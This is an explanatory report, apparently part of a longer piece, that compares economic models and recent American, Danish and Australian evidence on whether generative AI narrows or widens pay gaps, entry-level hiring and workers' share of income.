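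Job advertisements offer some support for the forecast. After 2022, American advertisements began to use less specialised vocabulary for the occupations that, according to the model, AI will simplify most. The difference had reached 0.4 standard deviations by early 2026, and there was no such trend before. However, employers may also have started writing advertisements with AI, which could change the wording even if the jobs stayed the same.

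The model leaves out unemployment and income from capital, and keeps the list of tasks in each occupation fixed. The paper justifies simplification by citing the experiments in which weaker workers caught up, though in other experiments they fell further behind.

### Easier entry against higher productivity

A second model predicts the opposite effect on inequality, even though AI also opens skilled jobs to more people in it. *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2026) builds on Autor and Thompson's ladder of expertise. In the model, AI lowers the expertise that occupations require, but it also saves time, which makes people already in an occupation more productive.

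The two economists use language models' ratings of tasks in 923 occupations to estimate that AI opens the average occupation to a further 11 per cent of the workforce and saves 17 per cent of working time. They then calculate the effect of each change alone and of both together. Their figures cover only differences in pay between occupations. The ratios here are calculated from the log pay gaps they report.

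| | Variance of log pay | 90/10 ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.201 | 3.2 |
| Easier entry only | 0.187 | 2.9 |
| Higher productivity only | 0.253 | 3.9 |
| Both | 0.230 | 3.5 |

Easier entry into occupations narrows pay gaps, but higher productivity widens them by more. When an occupation requires less expertise, it opens to people who previously fell just short, and few people fall just short of the most expert occupations. AI could automate about 30 per cent of the tasks of both university teaching assistants and aerospace engineers. This would open the teaching assistants' job to nearly 30 per cent more of the workforce, but the engineers' job to almost nobody new. The time AI saves keeps rising with expertise, so the most expert workers become more productive without facing much new competition.

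People in the upper middle of the pay scale get both effects, and the competition cancels part of their gain. Low earners save little time with AI, but some leave for better jobs, so employers have to pay the rest more. If this is right, opening up the professions would lower the pay of ordinary professionals more than that of the elite.

Hosseini and Lichtinger also built a version that follows the change over time. It leaves out productivity and gives each pair of occupations its own retraining time, since a nurse can become a doctor more easily than a lawyer. In this model, AI cuts the average retraining time from 1.15 years to 0.89. The variance of log pay between occupations eventually falls by 8.7 per cent, with half of the fall coming within five years and 80 per cent within nine. In the long run the number of lawyers and judges more than doubles and their pay falls by about 17 per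 cent, while pay for moving freight and stock rises by about 5 per cent because so many workers have left those jobs. The direction is plausible, but for the legal profession to double, law schools would also have to train the extra lawyers, licensing bodies admit them and clients hire them.

In the model, everyone in the same occupation earns the same pay. This is a serious omission, because Erosa and colleagues traced most of the past growth in inequality to differences within occupational groups. In Althoff and Reichardt's model, part of the narrowing occurs within occupations, as weaker workers catch up with stronger colleagues.

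### The tasks that remain

AI can also change which of a worker's skills matter without helping anyone do a task better. In Freund and Mann's model, a worker's log pay is an amount set by the occupation plus an average of the worker's skills, weighted by the time each task takes. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the freed time on the others, in proportion to the time they already took.

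In an invented example, a clerical job is half record-keeping and half dealing with customers. One clerk is excellent with records and average with customers, and the other is the reverse. Each earns $24.40 an hour. AI then takes over the records, so both clerks spend the whole day with customers. If nothing else changes, the first clerk's pay drops to $20 an hour and the second's rises to $29.80. A measure of how exposed the job is to AI would give both clerks the same score.

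In the 2025 version of their model, Freund and Mann held the price of each occupation's output fixed and left open how AI would affect overall inequality. The version they presented in June 2026 lets those prices adjust. It uses the 38 task skills they had estimated from Americans' pay and job histories, and assumes that language models take over part of each kind of task, mainly the information processing.

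They describe the result as "mildly progressive". Low-paid workers gain most, but the average gain at any wage level is at most about 3 per cent. The reward for analytical skill falls, while the rewards for social skill and skilled manual work rise. High earners tend to have more analytical skill, so their relative pay drops. They also tend to have more social skill, which presumably limits how far the wage gap narrows. Low earners would not gain the most without the shift in what people spend their time on.

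This is close to the pattern in Autor's reported remark, but on a much smaller scale than Althoff and Reichardt predict. Benzell and Myers's model helps to explain the smaller scale. In their model, automation can make workers equal only if they are alike in the skills that machines cannot supply. Autor assumes a weaker form of this condition, that physical and emotional skills vary modestly, but the workers in Freund and Mann's model differ considerably in the skills that remain.

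The averages also hide large changes for individuals. People in moderately exposed occupations gain on average, because AI takes over their chores and they do more of what they are good at, while people in highly exposed occupations lose on average, because AI takes over what they were best at. People who move into exposed occupations tend to gain, because AI entirely removes the task that used to keep them out, rather than simplifying it.

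Two features of the model probably make its estimate of inequality less reliable. Differences between occupations account for 13 per cent of the variation in log pay in the model but 30 per cent in the data, so the model understates how much changing occupation can affect pay. The model also assumes that AI can take over all or part of a task but cannot help a weak worker with the part that remains, which rules out simplification. However, the model does reproduce the past rise in the reward for social skill measured by Deming and by Edin and colleagues.

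### Moving between similar jobs

Some of the clerks who lose in Freund and Mann's model stay in their jobs because AI has changed their next-best jobs in the same way. Fan (2025) focuses on this problem in *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies*. A data analyst could most easily become a financial analyst or a market researcher, but AI threatens those jobs about as much. Management might be safer, but it requires different skills.

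Fan arranges 306 American occupations by how much cognitive, manual and interpersonal skill they use, and estimates how readily people move between them from how employment responded to the wage changes that earlier automation caused between 1980 and 2000. A standard model, which treats all moves as equally easy, implies that a 1 per cent rise in an occupation's relative pay attracts about 3.1 per cent more workers. In a model that allows some moves to be easier than others, the figure is 1.1 per cent for moves between different kinds of skill, compared with 4.8 per cent for moves within cognitive work, 4.4 per cent within interpersonal work and 2.1 per cent within manual work.

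Cognitive workers can therefore change jobs fairly easily, but mostly to other cognitive jobs, where AI is also reducing demand. When technology reduces demand for an occupation, lower wages absorb between 20 and 50 per cent of the shock and lower employment absorbs the rest. In the standard model, the wage share is always 30 per cent. Workers hit by past automation recovered only about a fifth of their lost wages by changing jobs.

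The same study finds real cases of the effect the Roy model predicts, in which weaker workers leave an occupation and its average pay falls less as a result. In the occupations most exposed to automation, average pay fell by about 26 per cent relative to unexposed ones. When Fan followed the same workers in the same jobs, the fall was about 45 per cent by 2019.

Fan does not calculate AI's effect on overall wage inequality. Past automation mostly hit manual and production workers, so their difficulty in moving to other jobs widened pay gaps. AI mainly affects cognitive jobs, many of them well paid, so the same difficulty could narrow pay gaps by concentrating losses among higher earners. The study also assumes that, for the same degree of exposure, AI will change relative wages as much as automation did. Nobody yet knows whether it will.

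When workers can move between occupations more easily, they spread both gains and losses. *Will AI Make Workers Better Off?*, published by the Berlin research institute RFBerlin, summarises a model of this by Fenella Carpena and Simon Galle. They took the productivity gains of consultants using AI and scaled them to other occupations according to their exposure to AI. In the model, real income rises by 8.7 per cent on average and by about 9.3 per cent for people who did not finish high school, while the most educated gain least. For someone earning $15 an hour, the difference between the average gain and the gain for people who did not finish high school is worth about nine cents an hour. Wages rise in every occupation, but the gains would be more unequal if moving were harder.

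### AI that advises and AI that works alone

The models so far treat AI as a change to tasks. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) instead examines how firms would reorganise around AI. Its model is purely theoretical, and the people in it differ only in how much they know. Less knowledgeable people do routine work and pass the problems they cannot solve to more knowledgeable people, who specialise in solving them and whose time is scarce. In a law firm, for example, juniors might handle ordinary contracts and take difficult clauses to a partner.

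AI adds a large supply of artificial agents, all with the same level of knowledge. If these agents can only give advice, the least knowledgeable people gain most, because they can solve harder problems without paying for an expert's time and AI doesn't compete with them for routine work. Experts gain less, because AI competes with them as advisers and cannot do routine work for them.

When AI can also work alone, the outcome depends on which problems it can solve. *Basic* autonomous AI can solve about the same problems as the people who do routine work, so it competes with them directly. The best experts turn to supervising machines, which leaves human workers with less knowledgeable advisers. As a result, the least knowledgeable people lose and the most knowledgeable gain. *Advanced* autonomous AI can solve the same problems as the human problem-solvers. The least knowledgeable people gain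 because they get cheap expert advice, and the top experts gain because they get cheap agents to do routine work under them. The less expert problem-solvers have to go back to routine work.

Autor hopes that AI will mainly advise people, which is the first of these arrangements. But total output is higher when AI works autonomously, so firms would have a reason to switch to autonomous AI once machines can do the work. A law that limited AI to advice would protect the least knowledgeable workers but lower total output.

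Ide and Talamàs suggest that differences in the AI's autonomy could explain the conflicting evidence, because the experiments in which weaker workers caught up mostly tested AI that gave advice. They also cite several studies in which AI favoured skilled workers, but one of these is the disavowed paper on materials scientists, which weakens that half of the argument.

They also mention a textbook example by the economist Romans Pancs, in which machines as capable as the ablest humans eliminate pay inequality. Autor and Thompson's ladder leads to much the same result. Neither result applies to carers or plumbers whose work depends on something other than knowledge, because these models leave out physical and emotional skills.

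### Why the models disagree

The table compares the predictions for pay, leaving aside income from capital.

| Model | Effect on pay gaps | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Althoff and Reichardt | Narrow a lot | AI lowers the skill that tasks require |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Widen modestly between occupations | Productivity gains at the top outweigh easier entry |
| Freund and Mann | Narrow slightly | Analytical skill, common among high earners, loses value |
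| Carpena and Galle, in RFBerlin | Narrow very slightly | Lower earners gain a little more, and job changes spread the gains |
| Fan | No overall estimate | AI hits similar jobs together, so exposed workers have few escapes |
| Ide and Talamàs, advice only | Narrow | AI helps the least knowledgeable without competing for their work |
| Ide and Talamàs, basic autonomous AI | Widen | AI competes with the least knowledgeable and works for experts |
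| Ide and Talamàs, advanced autonomous AI | Both ends gain | AI gives cheap advice to some and cheap labour to others |

Much of the disagreement between the first two rows comes from one number, which measures how easily the economy can replace the output of one occupation with that of another. It plays the same part as σ in the race between education and technology, but applies to occupations instead of education groups. As in the example of the translators, higher productivity mostly cuts the price of a service when σ is low, while workers keep most of the gain when σ is high. For small changes, the demand formula in both models gives

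change in relative pay ≈ (1 − 1/σ) × productivity gain − (1/σ) × growth in the number of workers

Suppose AI makes an occupation 10 per cent more productive and also brings in 10 per cent more workers.

| Value of σ | Used by | Effect of productivity | Effect of new workers | Change in relative pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 | Althoff and Reichardt | +3.6% | −6.4% | −2.7% |
| 2 | Freund and Mann | +5% | −5% | 0 |
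| 5 | Hosseini and Lichtinger | +8% | −2% | +6% |

The same technology lowers the occupation's relative pay in the first row and raises it in the last. If the occupation is highly paid, pay gaps narrow in the first case and widen in the second. The estimates that Althoff and Reichardt and Freund and Mann cite run from about 1.3 to 2.1, while Hosseini and Lichtinger simply call 5 a standard value. A higher figure is partly justified because they divide work into many more occupations, and narrow occupations should be easier to substitute. But Fan uses 1.34 with 306 occupations. At a value near 2, productivity would widen pay gaps less and entry would narrow them more, so Hosseini and Lichtinger's prediction of rising inequality could well reverse.

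The size of the predicted narrowing depends more on simplification. Althoff and Reichardt include it and find a large effect, while Freund and Mann leave it out and find a small one. This difference also helps explain why the two models disagree about social skill. In Althoff and Reichardt's model, AI makes socially demanding tasks easier, so the premium for social skill shrinks. In Freund and Mann's, AI takes over paperwork and leaves workers more time with people, so the premium grows.

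Most of these models predict narrower pay gaps, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Nearly all their numerical estimates depend on language models' judgements of what AI can do, which are the most uncertain part of the analysis. Althoff and Reichardt compared language models' ratings of skill requirements with those of two human experts and found a correlation of 0.70, but they tested only economists' tasks done without AI. No comparable check exists for the more important judgement of how much skill each task will require once people do it with AI.

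## What has happened to pay since generative AI spread?

Wages are a better test of Autor's argument than estimates of what AI can do. American pay gaps have narrowed since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, which is consistent with his argument. But they began narrowing years earlier, and almost entirely in the lower half of the pay scale, where easier access to knowledge should matter least.

### The gap between high and low earners

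The Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a left-leaning Washington think tank, tracks hourly pay across the pay scale. The table's 2025 wages come from EPI's *Low-wage workers faced worsening affordability in 2025 as wage growth stalled*. The earlier wages, in 2025 dollars, are calculated from the report's figures for growth after inflation.

| Year | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | 90/10 ratio | 90th ÷ median | Median ÷ 10th |
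|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $11.65 | $22.47 | $55.99 | 4.81 | 2.49 | 1.93 |
| 2019 | $12.66 | $24.07 | $60.08 | 4.75 | 2.50 | 1.90 |
| 2022 | $13.71 | $24.84 | $62.91 | 4.59 | 2.53 | 1.81 |
| 2025 | $14.56 | $25.67 | $64.52 | 4.43 | 2.51 | 1.76 |

Nearly three fifths of the fall in the 90/10 ratio had happened by 2022, and ChatGPT came out only in the last weeks of that year. The rest is hard to credit to AI as well. If knowledge were losing its value, high earners should have lost ground to people in the middle, yet the 90th-percentile wage has stayed at about two and a half times the median. All the narrowing came from low earners catching up with the middle. (The survey behind these figures cannot measure very high pay, so any superstar effects would not appear in them.)

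The college premium fits Autor's argument better. José Azar and two co-authors, in research excerpted on Marginal Revolution, estimate that it fell from 0.626 in 2022 to 0.575 in 2026. If these are log differences, as is usual, graduates' pay advantage fell from about 87 per cent to 78 per cent. With the value of σ that Autor, Goldin and Katz estimated, a fall that fast means demand for graduates grew about two percentage points a year more slowly than their supply. Azar and his co-authors calculate that relative demand itself shrank, the first sustained decline in a series that goes back to 1914.

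They attribute about 28 per cent of the fall to slower wage growth in occupations exposed to AI, where graduates are concentrated. Without that slower growth, the premium would still have dropped to about 80 per cent. They call the link "noncausal", and the blogger who posted the abstract doubts that AI caused the change at all. The result also depends on the measure used. The College Board, which runs American college entrance tests, says that full-time workers with four-year degrees earn about 60 per cent more than high-school graduates and that this premium has been stable for decades.

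### Why pay gaps were already narrowing

Between 2019 and 2025, pay after inflation rose by 15.0 per cent at the 10th percentile and by 7.4 per cent at the 90th. EPI attributes the faster growth among low-paid workers mainly to a labour shortage. As the economy recovered from the pandemic, employers rushed to hire, and these workers could demand higher pay. EPI cites the economist Arindrajit Dube, who found that changes in workers' age, education and gender do not account for the pattern.

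Events in 2025 support this explanation. Employers added an average of 49,000 jobs a month, down from 168,000 the year before. Real pay fell by 0.3 per cent at the 10th percentile and rose by 0.4 per cent at the 90th. The narrowing stopped when the labour market cooled, even though more people were using AI than ever.

Higher minimum wages are another likely cause. Katz lists minimum wages among the institutions that shape pay, and many American states raised theirs during this period. Pay at the 10th percentile started rising in 2015, before the pandemic, after spending most of the previous 35 years below its 1979 level. Higher minimum wages and a shortage of workers both raise the lowest pay, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

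Bengali, Valletta and Zhao (2025), in *Explaining Stagnation in the College Wage Premium*, conclude that the premium stopped rising because technology no longer favoured graduates as strongly as before. Camner McKay, describing their work, adds that by the 2000s firms could more easily replace graduates with people who had only finished high school.

Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo (2026), in *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change*, offer a reason. Using text data on new technologies, they find that a technology needs highly skilled workers when it is new and fewer of them as it ages. Inventors produced new technologies faster from the 1970s, then slowed down in the 2000s. In their model, the speed-up raises the college premium by 32 per cent, and the slowdown starts to reverse that increase in the 2010s. If they are right, a burst of new AI products could at first raise the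 demand for graduates again, the opposite of what Autor hopes for.

### Who works in exposed jobs?

AI can narrow pay gaps by lowering pay in exposed occupations only if those occupations pay well. They do on one common index, which scores each occupation by how far the abilities it requires overlap with what AI can do. Lawyers, financial managers and software developers fall in the top quarter, and waiters, truck drivers and construction labourers in the bottom quarter. Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero (2026), in *Practice Makes Perfect*, calculate that before ChatGPT, workers in the top quarter earned roughly 90 per cent more than those in the bottom quarter and had 3.6 more years of schooling.

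Other indices give different results. An index used by Australia's employment department measures how easily AI could automate a job, and it ranks filing clerks, keyboard operators and telemarketers among the most exposed. Those jobs are not especially well paid, so wage gaps could widen if their pay fell. Monroe (2025) adds in *Workplace exposure to artificial intelligence is higher among U.S. workers with higher wages* that the pattern depends on how people use AI.

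Nearly half of American workers use generative AI, according to surveys cited in *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The most detailed figures come from Denmark, in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026). In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, teachers and lawyers. Where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40 per cent of workers had used one at work and 7 per cent did so daily. Where employers encouraged use, bought a chatbot and provided training, 93 per cent had used one and 28 per cent did so daily.

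### Pay in exposed occupations

Any effect of these tools on pay should appear first among the people who use them. Humlum and Vestergaard linked their survey to official monthly records of pay and hours, then compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT's release. Two years after the release, the average difference in earnings was close to zero, and the estimates exclude any effect larger than 2 per cent. The same was true of daily users and of people who said the tools saved them a lot of time.

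However, this comparison could miss the effect Autor describes. If AI makes translation cheap, translators who don't use it lose customers too. Pay would then fall equally for users and non-users, and the difference between them would stay at zero. The records also stop in December 2024, before the much more capable models of 2025 and 2026.

One Danish result supports Autor's hope that AI will open up better jobs. Chatbot users were more likely than non-users to change occupation, most often moving into IT support and office work, which require no formal credentials. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other workers. Too few users switched to raise average earnings, and chatbots may not have caused the moves, since people keen to change jobs may also be keen to try new tools.

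American researchers have instead compared whole occupations, which can reveal a fall in pay that affects AI users and non-users alike. *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) looks at industries such as finance, information and professional services, and compares an occupation more exposed to AI than 90 per cent of the others with one more exposed than only 10 per cent. By 2025, median hourly pay in the more exposed occupation was 4.9 per cent lower than it would have been if pay in both had grown at the same rate. Starting pay was 10.8 per cent lower by mid-2026, though the starting pay figures are partly estimated from job titles, employers and locations.

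If pay in well-paid occupations falls relative to pay in others, the gaps between occupations narrow. But the losses within well-paid occupations fell mainly on junior staff, which widens the gap between them and their senior colleagues. Between the same two levels of exposure, pay dropped by about 7.5 per cent in junior positions and 3.2 per cent in mid-level ones, with no clear change in senior ones.

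Azar and colleagues also suggest that pay may be falling for a reason unrelated to the value of knowledge. The rate at which workers in the more exposed occupations moved straight from one employer to another fell by more than a quarter. Employers can pay less when their staff have nowhere else to go, even if the work is worth as much as before. Part of the fall may reflect a general slowdown, since Fortune (2025) reports that the typical raise for Americans who changed jobs shrank from 20 per cent in 2022 to 7 per cent in July 2025, but the researchers allowed for this by comparing more and less exposed workers within the same firms.

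In payroll records, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found little difference in base pay between jobs more and less exposed to AI, and no obvious link between exposure and starting pay for young recruits. Their data exclude bonuses and shares, which make up a large part of pay in the more exposed professions, and firms may be slow to change salaries. Similarly, *AI and employment in Australia* (2026), by the country's employment department (DEWR), summarises a study of linked government records in which earnings in exposed occupations did no worse overall than in others.

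### Fewer jobs for beginners

The strongest evidence of change concerns hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use monthly records from ADP, which runs payrolls for many American employers, to follow a fixed set of firms that together employ between 3.5 and 5 million people. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11 per cent, while their number in other occupations rose by about 10 per cent. Young people's employment in exposed jobs is therefore 19 per cent below where it would be if it had kept pace with the other occupations (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the shortfall was 15 per cent.

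Experienced workers show no such gap. Firms are hiring fewer young workers, but young workers are not losing their jobs more often than before. The falls in employment are concentrated in occupations where data on conversations with Anthropic's model Claude show that people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment is flat or rising in occupations where people use AI more to assist their own work.

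Researchers dispute whether AI is the cause. Interest rates began rising in March 2022, and Brookings describes a study by Iscenko and Curto Millet that found job advertisements in AI-exposed occupations started falling that year, before ChatGPT was released. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to be the least exposed to AI, and that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. But their measure of sensitivity dates from before 2020 and may not capture how the 2022 increases affected office work.

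The pandemic also complicates matters. By mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations had risen about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed. Their relative employment then fell about 30 points. About 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier gain, and the other 17 took it below its 2018 and 2019 level.

Adjusting for education changes the estimates more. When the researchers compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths falls from 18 points to 9. Part of the original gap may therefore reflect another problem in graduate jobs, such as schooling disrupted by the pandemic. But AI may be hurting graduate jobs because it supplies what graduates learned, in which case the comparison removes part of AI's effect. EPI's *Class of 2026* points out that unemployment has also risen among young people without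 degrees, who are much less likely to work in exposed occupations.

The payroll firms may not be typical. They are larger than average. Between 2022 and 2024, their data showed a gap of about 13 points, while a national survey showed a gap of about 2 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

Young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI has fallen in Denmark too, but Humlum and Vestergaard found that firms that encouraged chatbot use cut it no more than firms that did not. This is the strongest evidence against blaming AI for the decline. An employer might stop hiring juniors before adopting AI because it expects AI to replace them, but that would be an effect of beliefs about AI rather than of its capabilities.

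The signs are weaker in Australia. Between November 2022 and February 2026, employment grew by 5.6 per cent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to generative AI and by 9.5 per cent in the least exposed fifth. DEWR estimates that an occupation one standard deviation more exposed than average had about 2 per cent fewer workers than its earlier trend implied. The result is no longer statistically significant with two other measures of exposure, or if the model leaves out the pandemic years. Overall, employment has grown slightly faster among Australians aged 20 to 24 than among those aged 25 and over.

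### Is formal knowledge losing value?

If cognitive skill is losing value, pay gaps should shrink within occupations as well as between them. The most direct test would compare workers in the same occupation whose reasoning or numeracy has been measured, and check whether higher scores raise pay less than they used to. The American and Swedish studies of this kind, by Deming and by Edin and colleagues, use data that end about a decade before ChatGPT was released.

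Levy Yeyati and colleagues come closest, using years of schooling in place of test scores. They analysed about 650,000 hourly pay reports from an official American survey between 2018 and June 2026, and compared people with different amounts of schooling in the same occupation. In the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI, each extra year of schooling went with roughly 7.5 per cent more pay before ChatGPT's release and 6.9 per cent more afterwards. In the least exposed quarter, the figure stayed at 1.7 per cent. The drop appeared in the first year after the release, and they found no similar drop at the start of the pandemic.

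This fall in the return to schooling is what Autor's argument predicts, if schooling stands for the formal knowledge that AI can supply, but it is small. Workers in these occupations with four extra years of schooling used to earn about 35 per cent more, and now earn about 32 per cent more. If we assume that workers' schooling has a standard deviation of two years, the change lowers the variance of log wages among them by about 0.003. By comparison, Erosa and colleagues found a total variance of 0.49 among American men.

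Absawy (2026), using the same survey, reports that the education premium in exposed occupations has risen. The disagreement may result from how the survey records high salaries. Until 2023, it recorded any weekly pay above $2,884.61 as exactly that amount. It then began recording an average for top earners instead, and this change alone made recorded pay at the top jump. More than 10% of workers in exposed occupations earn above the limit, compared with less than 1% elsewhere. Levy Yeyati and colleagues treat these salaries only as "above the limit", and get nearly the same result when they apply a single limit to all years. When they use the new averages as recorded, the effect of schooling moves towards zero.

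They also looked at experience, which they treat as a proxy for judgement learned through practice. In exposed occupations, an extra year of experience now raises pay by more than it used to early in a career, and by less than it used to late in one. Their main estimates imply that the pay of someone just starting work has fallen by about 3 per cent relative to that of a colleague with 18 years' experience. The pay of workers near the end of their careers has also fallen relative to that colleague's, perhaps because some of what they know applies to older ways of working.

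A Dallas Fed analysis attributes beginners' losses to AI's ability to supply textbook knowledge, which is the expert part of a new graduate's job but a chore for an experienced colleague. Autor and Thompson give a similar explanation in their example of junior and senior engineers.

### How missing beginners distort the figures

Fewer entry-level jobs can make pay in a profession exposed to AI appear to rise when it is falling. Suppose a law firm has ten juniors on $30 an hour and ten seniors on $60, so the average is $45. AI then lowers everybody's pay by 5 per cent, to $28.50 and $57, and the firm stops replacing juniors until only five are left. The average is now $47.50, so official figures would show a rise of nearly 6 per cent even though every lawyer earns less.

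The measured return to schooling or experience could also shift if firms hire only the most able beginners, a selection effect like the one Fan found in past automation. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by following the same people over time, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues did, though this method leaves out graduates whom no firm hired. Among people who stayed with the same employer, base pay grew slightly more slowly in jobs exposed to AI.

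What happens to those graduates also affects the college premium. If they take jobs in shops and cafés, graduates' average pay falls and the premium shrinks, even though graduates in professional jobs earn as much as before. If they are unemployed, the wage figures exclude them, so the premium overstates graduates' prospects.

Hiring fewer juniors could eventually raise the pay premium for expertise. A law firm that hires half as many juniors now will have far fewer lawyers with ten years' experience in the late 2030s. Unless AI can do their work by then, those lawyers will be scarcer than senior lawyers are today and able to charge more. If pay gaps narrow in the 2020s, they could then widen again in the 2030s.

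## Could a smaller skill premium leave workers worse off, or society more unequal?

If AI shrank the premium for cognitive skill, wages could become more equal only because the pay of the best-paid workers fell to the level of everyone else's. Wages could also converge while profits and dividends, which wage statistics leave out, grew much faster than pay. Autor has raised both possibilities.

### Skills that nearly everyone has

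If people have similar physical and emotional skills, a job that requires only those skills will pay them all about the same, and not much, because nearly anyone can do it. As Autor said at GovAI's 2021 webinar, "You can't make a living just being empathetic." He expected people to keep an advantage in work that requires expertise as well as flexibility and contact with others. A nurse earns a good living from her kindness partly because she also knows which symptoms are dangerous. If software can flag those symptoms for anyone who is kind, hospitals will have many more candidates to choose from.

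Autor was blunter in April 2026, when he and Acemoglu appeared on the comedian Jon Stewart's podcast (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2026). He said that a future in which everyone carries boxes from the UPS truck to the front door is very different from one in which everyone does medical care. The box carriers would earn equal wages, but that alone would not make them well off.

Autor expects software development to split in two. A small number of specialists will build AI models and run data centres for high pay, while an almost unlimited number of "vibe coders", who describe a program and let AI write it, will earn about as much as Uber drivers. Pay within software would then become more unequal, even though many more people could produce a working program.

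### Crowding into care and manual work

When professionals who lose their jobs to AI move into work that AI cannot do, they can lower the pay of people already doing that work. In a hypothetical town, 70 carers earn $15 an hour and 30 analysts earn $45. Customers spend $2,400 an hour in total, $1,050 on care and $1,350 on analysis. AI then takes over much of the analysis. Sixteen analysts keep their jobs at $25 an hour, and the other 14 become carers. Analysts' total pay falls by $950 an hour, to $400. An AI company takes some of that $950, and customers spend the rest on care.

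| | AI company's hourly income | Carers' pay | Analysts' pay | Analysts' pay ÷ carers' pay | Workers' share of all income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | none | $15.00 | $45 | 3.0 | 100% |
| Company takes everything | $950 | $12.50 | $25 | 2.0 | 60% |
| Company takes most | $740 | $15.00 | $25 | 1.7 | 69% |
| Company takes a third | $320 | $20.00 | $25 | 1.25 | 87% |

Pay becomes more equal in every case. But if the company takes the whole $950, all workers earn less than before, including the original carers, who now share the same $1,050 with 14 newcomers. Carers earn more than before only if customers save more than $210 of the $950 and spend it on care.

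Displaced workers have ended up worse off before. On Stewart's podcast, Acemoglu said that British weavers lost about two thirds of their earnings after power looms came in, though they could still find unskilled factory work. Autor told Mounk that when Chinese competition destroyed American factory jobs after 2001, the workers hung on, left the labour force or took service jobs that typically paid much less. Those shocks hit a few occupations and places. Acemoglu fears that AI will hit many occupations at once, leaving no healthy part of the labour market to absorb the people who lose their jobs. He does not expect this soon.

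The speed of the change matters as much as its size. Autor pointed out that the United States has about as many call-centre workers as long-haul truck drivers, some 3.5 million of each. Companies won't replace all their trucks as soon as good driverless ones go on sale, so trucking employment can shrink by a couple of percentage points a year as drivers retire and fewer young people join. A company can replace its call-centre staff much faster, because it only has to change its software. Crowding is therefore a greater risk when machines take over cognitive work than physical work.

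### Will richer customers pay more for care?

The example assumes that the town's total spending stays at $2,400 an hour. The main reply to the crowding argument is that real spending would grow, because when machines raise output, people become richer and buy more of everything, including one another's services. In the webinar, Autor listed sommeliers, drama therapists and mental health counsellors among the jobs that exist because incomes rose. By his count, more than two thirds of the jobs Americans did in 2018 had not existed in 1940. If the town's spending rose by a quarter and the extra $600 an hour all went to care, carers would earn about $19.60 even if the AI company kept its $950.

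Workers can benefit without becoming more productive themselves. A hairdresser takes about as long to cut hair as one did two generations ago, but earns more because customers are richer and salons have to compete with other employers for staff.

But the American record since the 1970s shows that this process can fail for a long time. As Autor told the webinar, average pay kept up with productivity until the early 2000s, while the median worker's pay had hardly grown since the mid-1970s. Demand for in-person services grew over those decades, but workers whom computers had displaced from other jobs helped hold pay down.

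The labour shortage that raised low pay after the pandemic could last longer in care, because an ageing population will need more carers. But AI could end that shortage if it pushed millions of office workers into care jobs. Low earners would then stop catching up with middle earners, even though AI had narrowed the gap between middle and high earners.

### Equal wages and unequal incomes

Even if every worker gained, total income could become more unequal. Economists often measure income inequality with the *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and close to 1 when one person has nearly all of it. The table shows a village of ten people: six carers, three analysts and one person who owns all the capital and does no paid work.

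| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Each carer's income | $30,000 | $45,000 |
| Each analyst's income | $90,000 | $95,000 |
| The owner's income | $250,000 | $555,000 |
| Labour share | 64% | 50% |
| Gini coefficient, wages only | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Gini coefficient, all income | 0.41 | 0.48 |

All ten people are better off and wages are much more equal, but the owner's gains increase inequality by more than the narrower wage gap reduces it. Measured by wages alone, inequality would have fallen by a third.

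In the United States, the 90/10 wage ratio has fallen since 2019, while workers' share of income has reached a record low. *Productivity and Costs* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) reports that workers received 52.8 per cent of the output of American businesses outside farming in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. The index in *Nonfarm Business Sector* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) implies a further fall to about 52.4 per cent in the third quarter. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the share was 66.2 per cent in late 1960. If workers still received that share of today's output, their pay would be about a quarter higher.

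A broader measure shows a similar result. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) puts employees' wages and benefits at 49.6 per cent of all income generated in the United States in the third quarter. The annual share is on course to fall below half for the first time since records began in 1929.

AI is probably not the main cause of the fall in workers' share of income so far. The decline began decades ago, and GDN Online attributes it to weaker unions and globalisation, among other things. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, reports that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the recent productivity gains predate AI. Some of the long decline may not involve machines. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) cites the economist Matthew Rognlie's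 finding that much of the measured rise in capital's share came from housing and from companies charging higher margins. The Bureau of Labor Statistics leaves owner-occupied housing out of its figures, so housing explains less of the fall they show, but higher margins could still explain a good deal of it.

A falling labour share does not always mean falling pay, because workers can receive a smaller part of a larger total. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that further automation in the United States would reduce the labour share and raise average wages. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) derives the conditions under which both happen. In its model, AI raises wages but lowers the labour share when

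1 < σ < 1/α

σ measures how easily AI can replace labour, and α is the weight of ordinary capital, such as buildings, in production. If α is one third, AI raises wages while lowering the labour share only when σ is between 1 and 3. Below 1, AI raises both wages and the labour share. Above 3, AI replaces people so easily that wages fall even though output rises.

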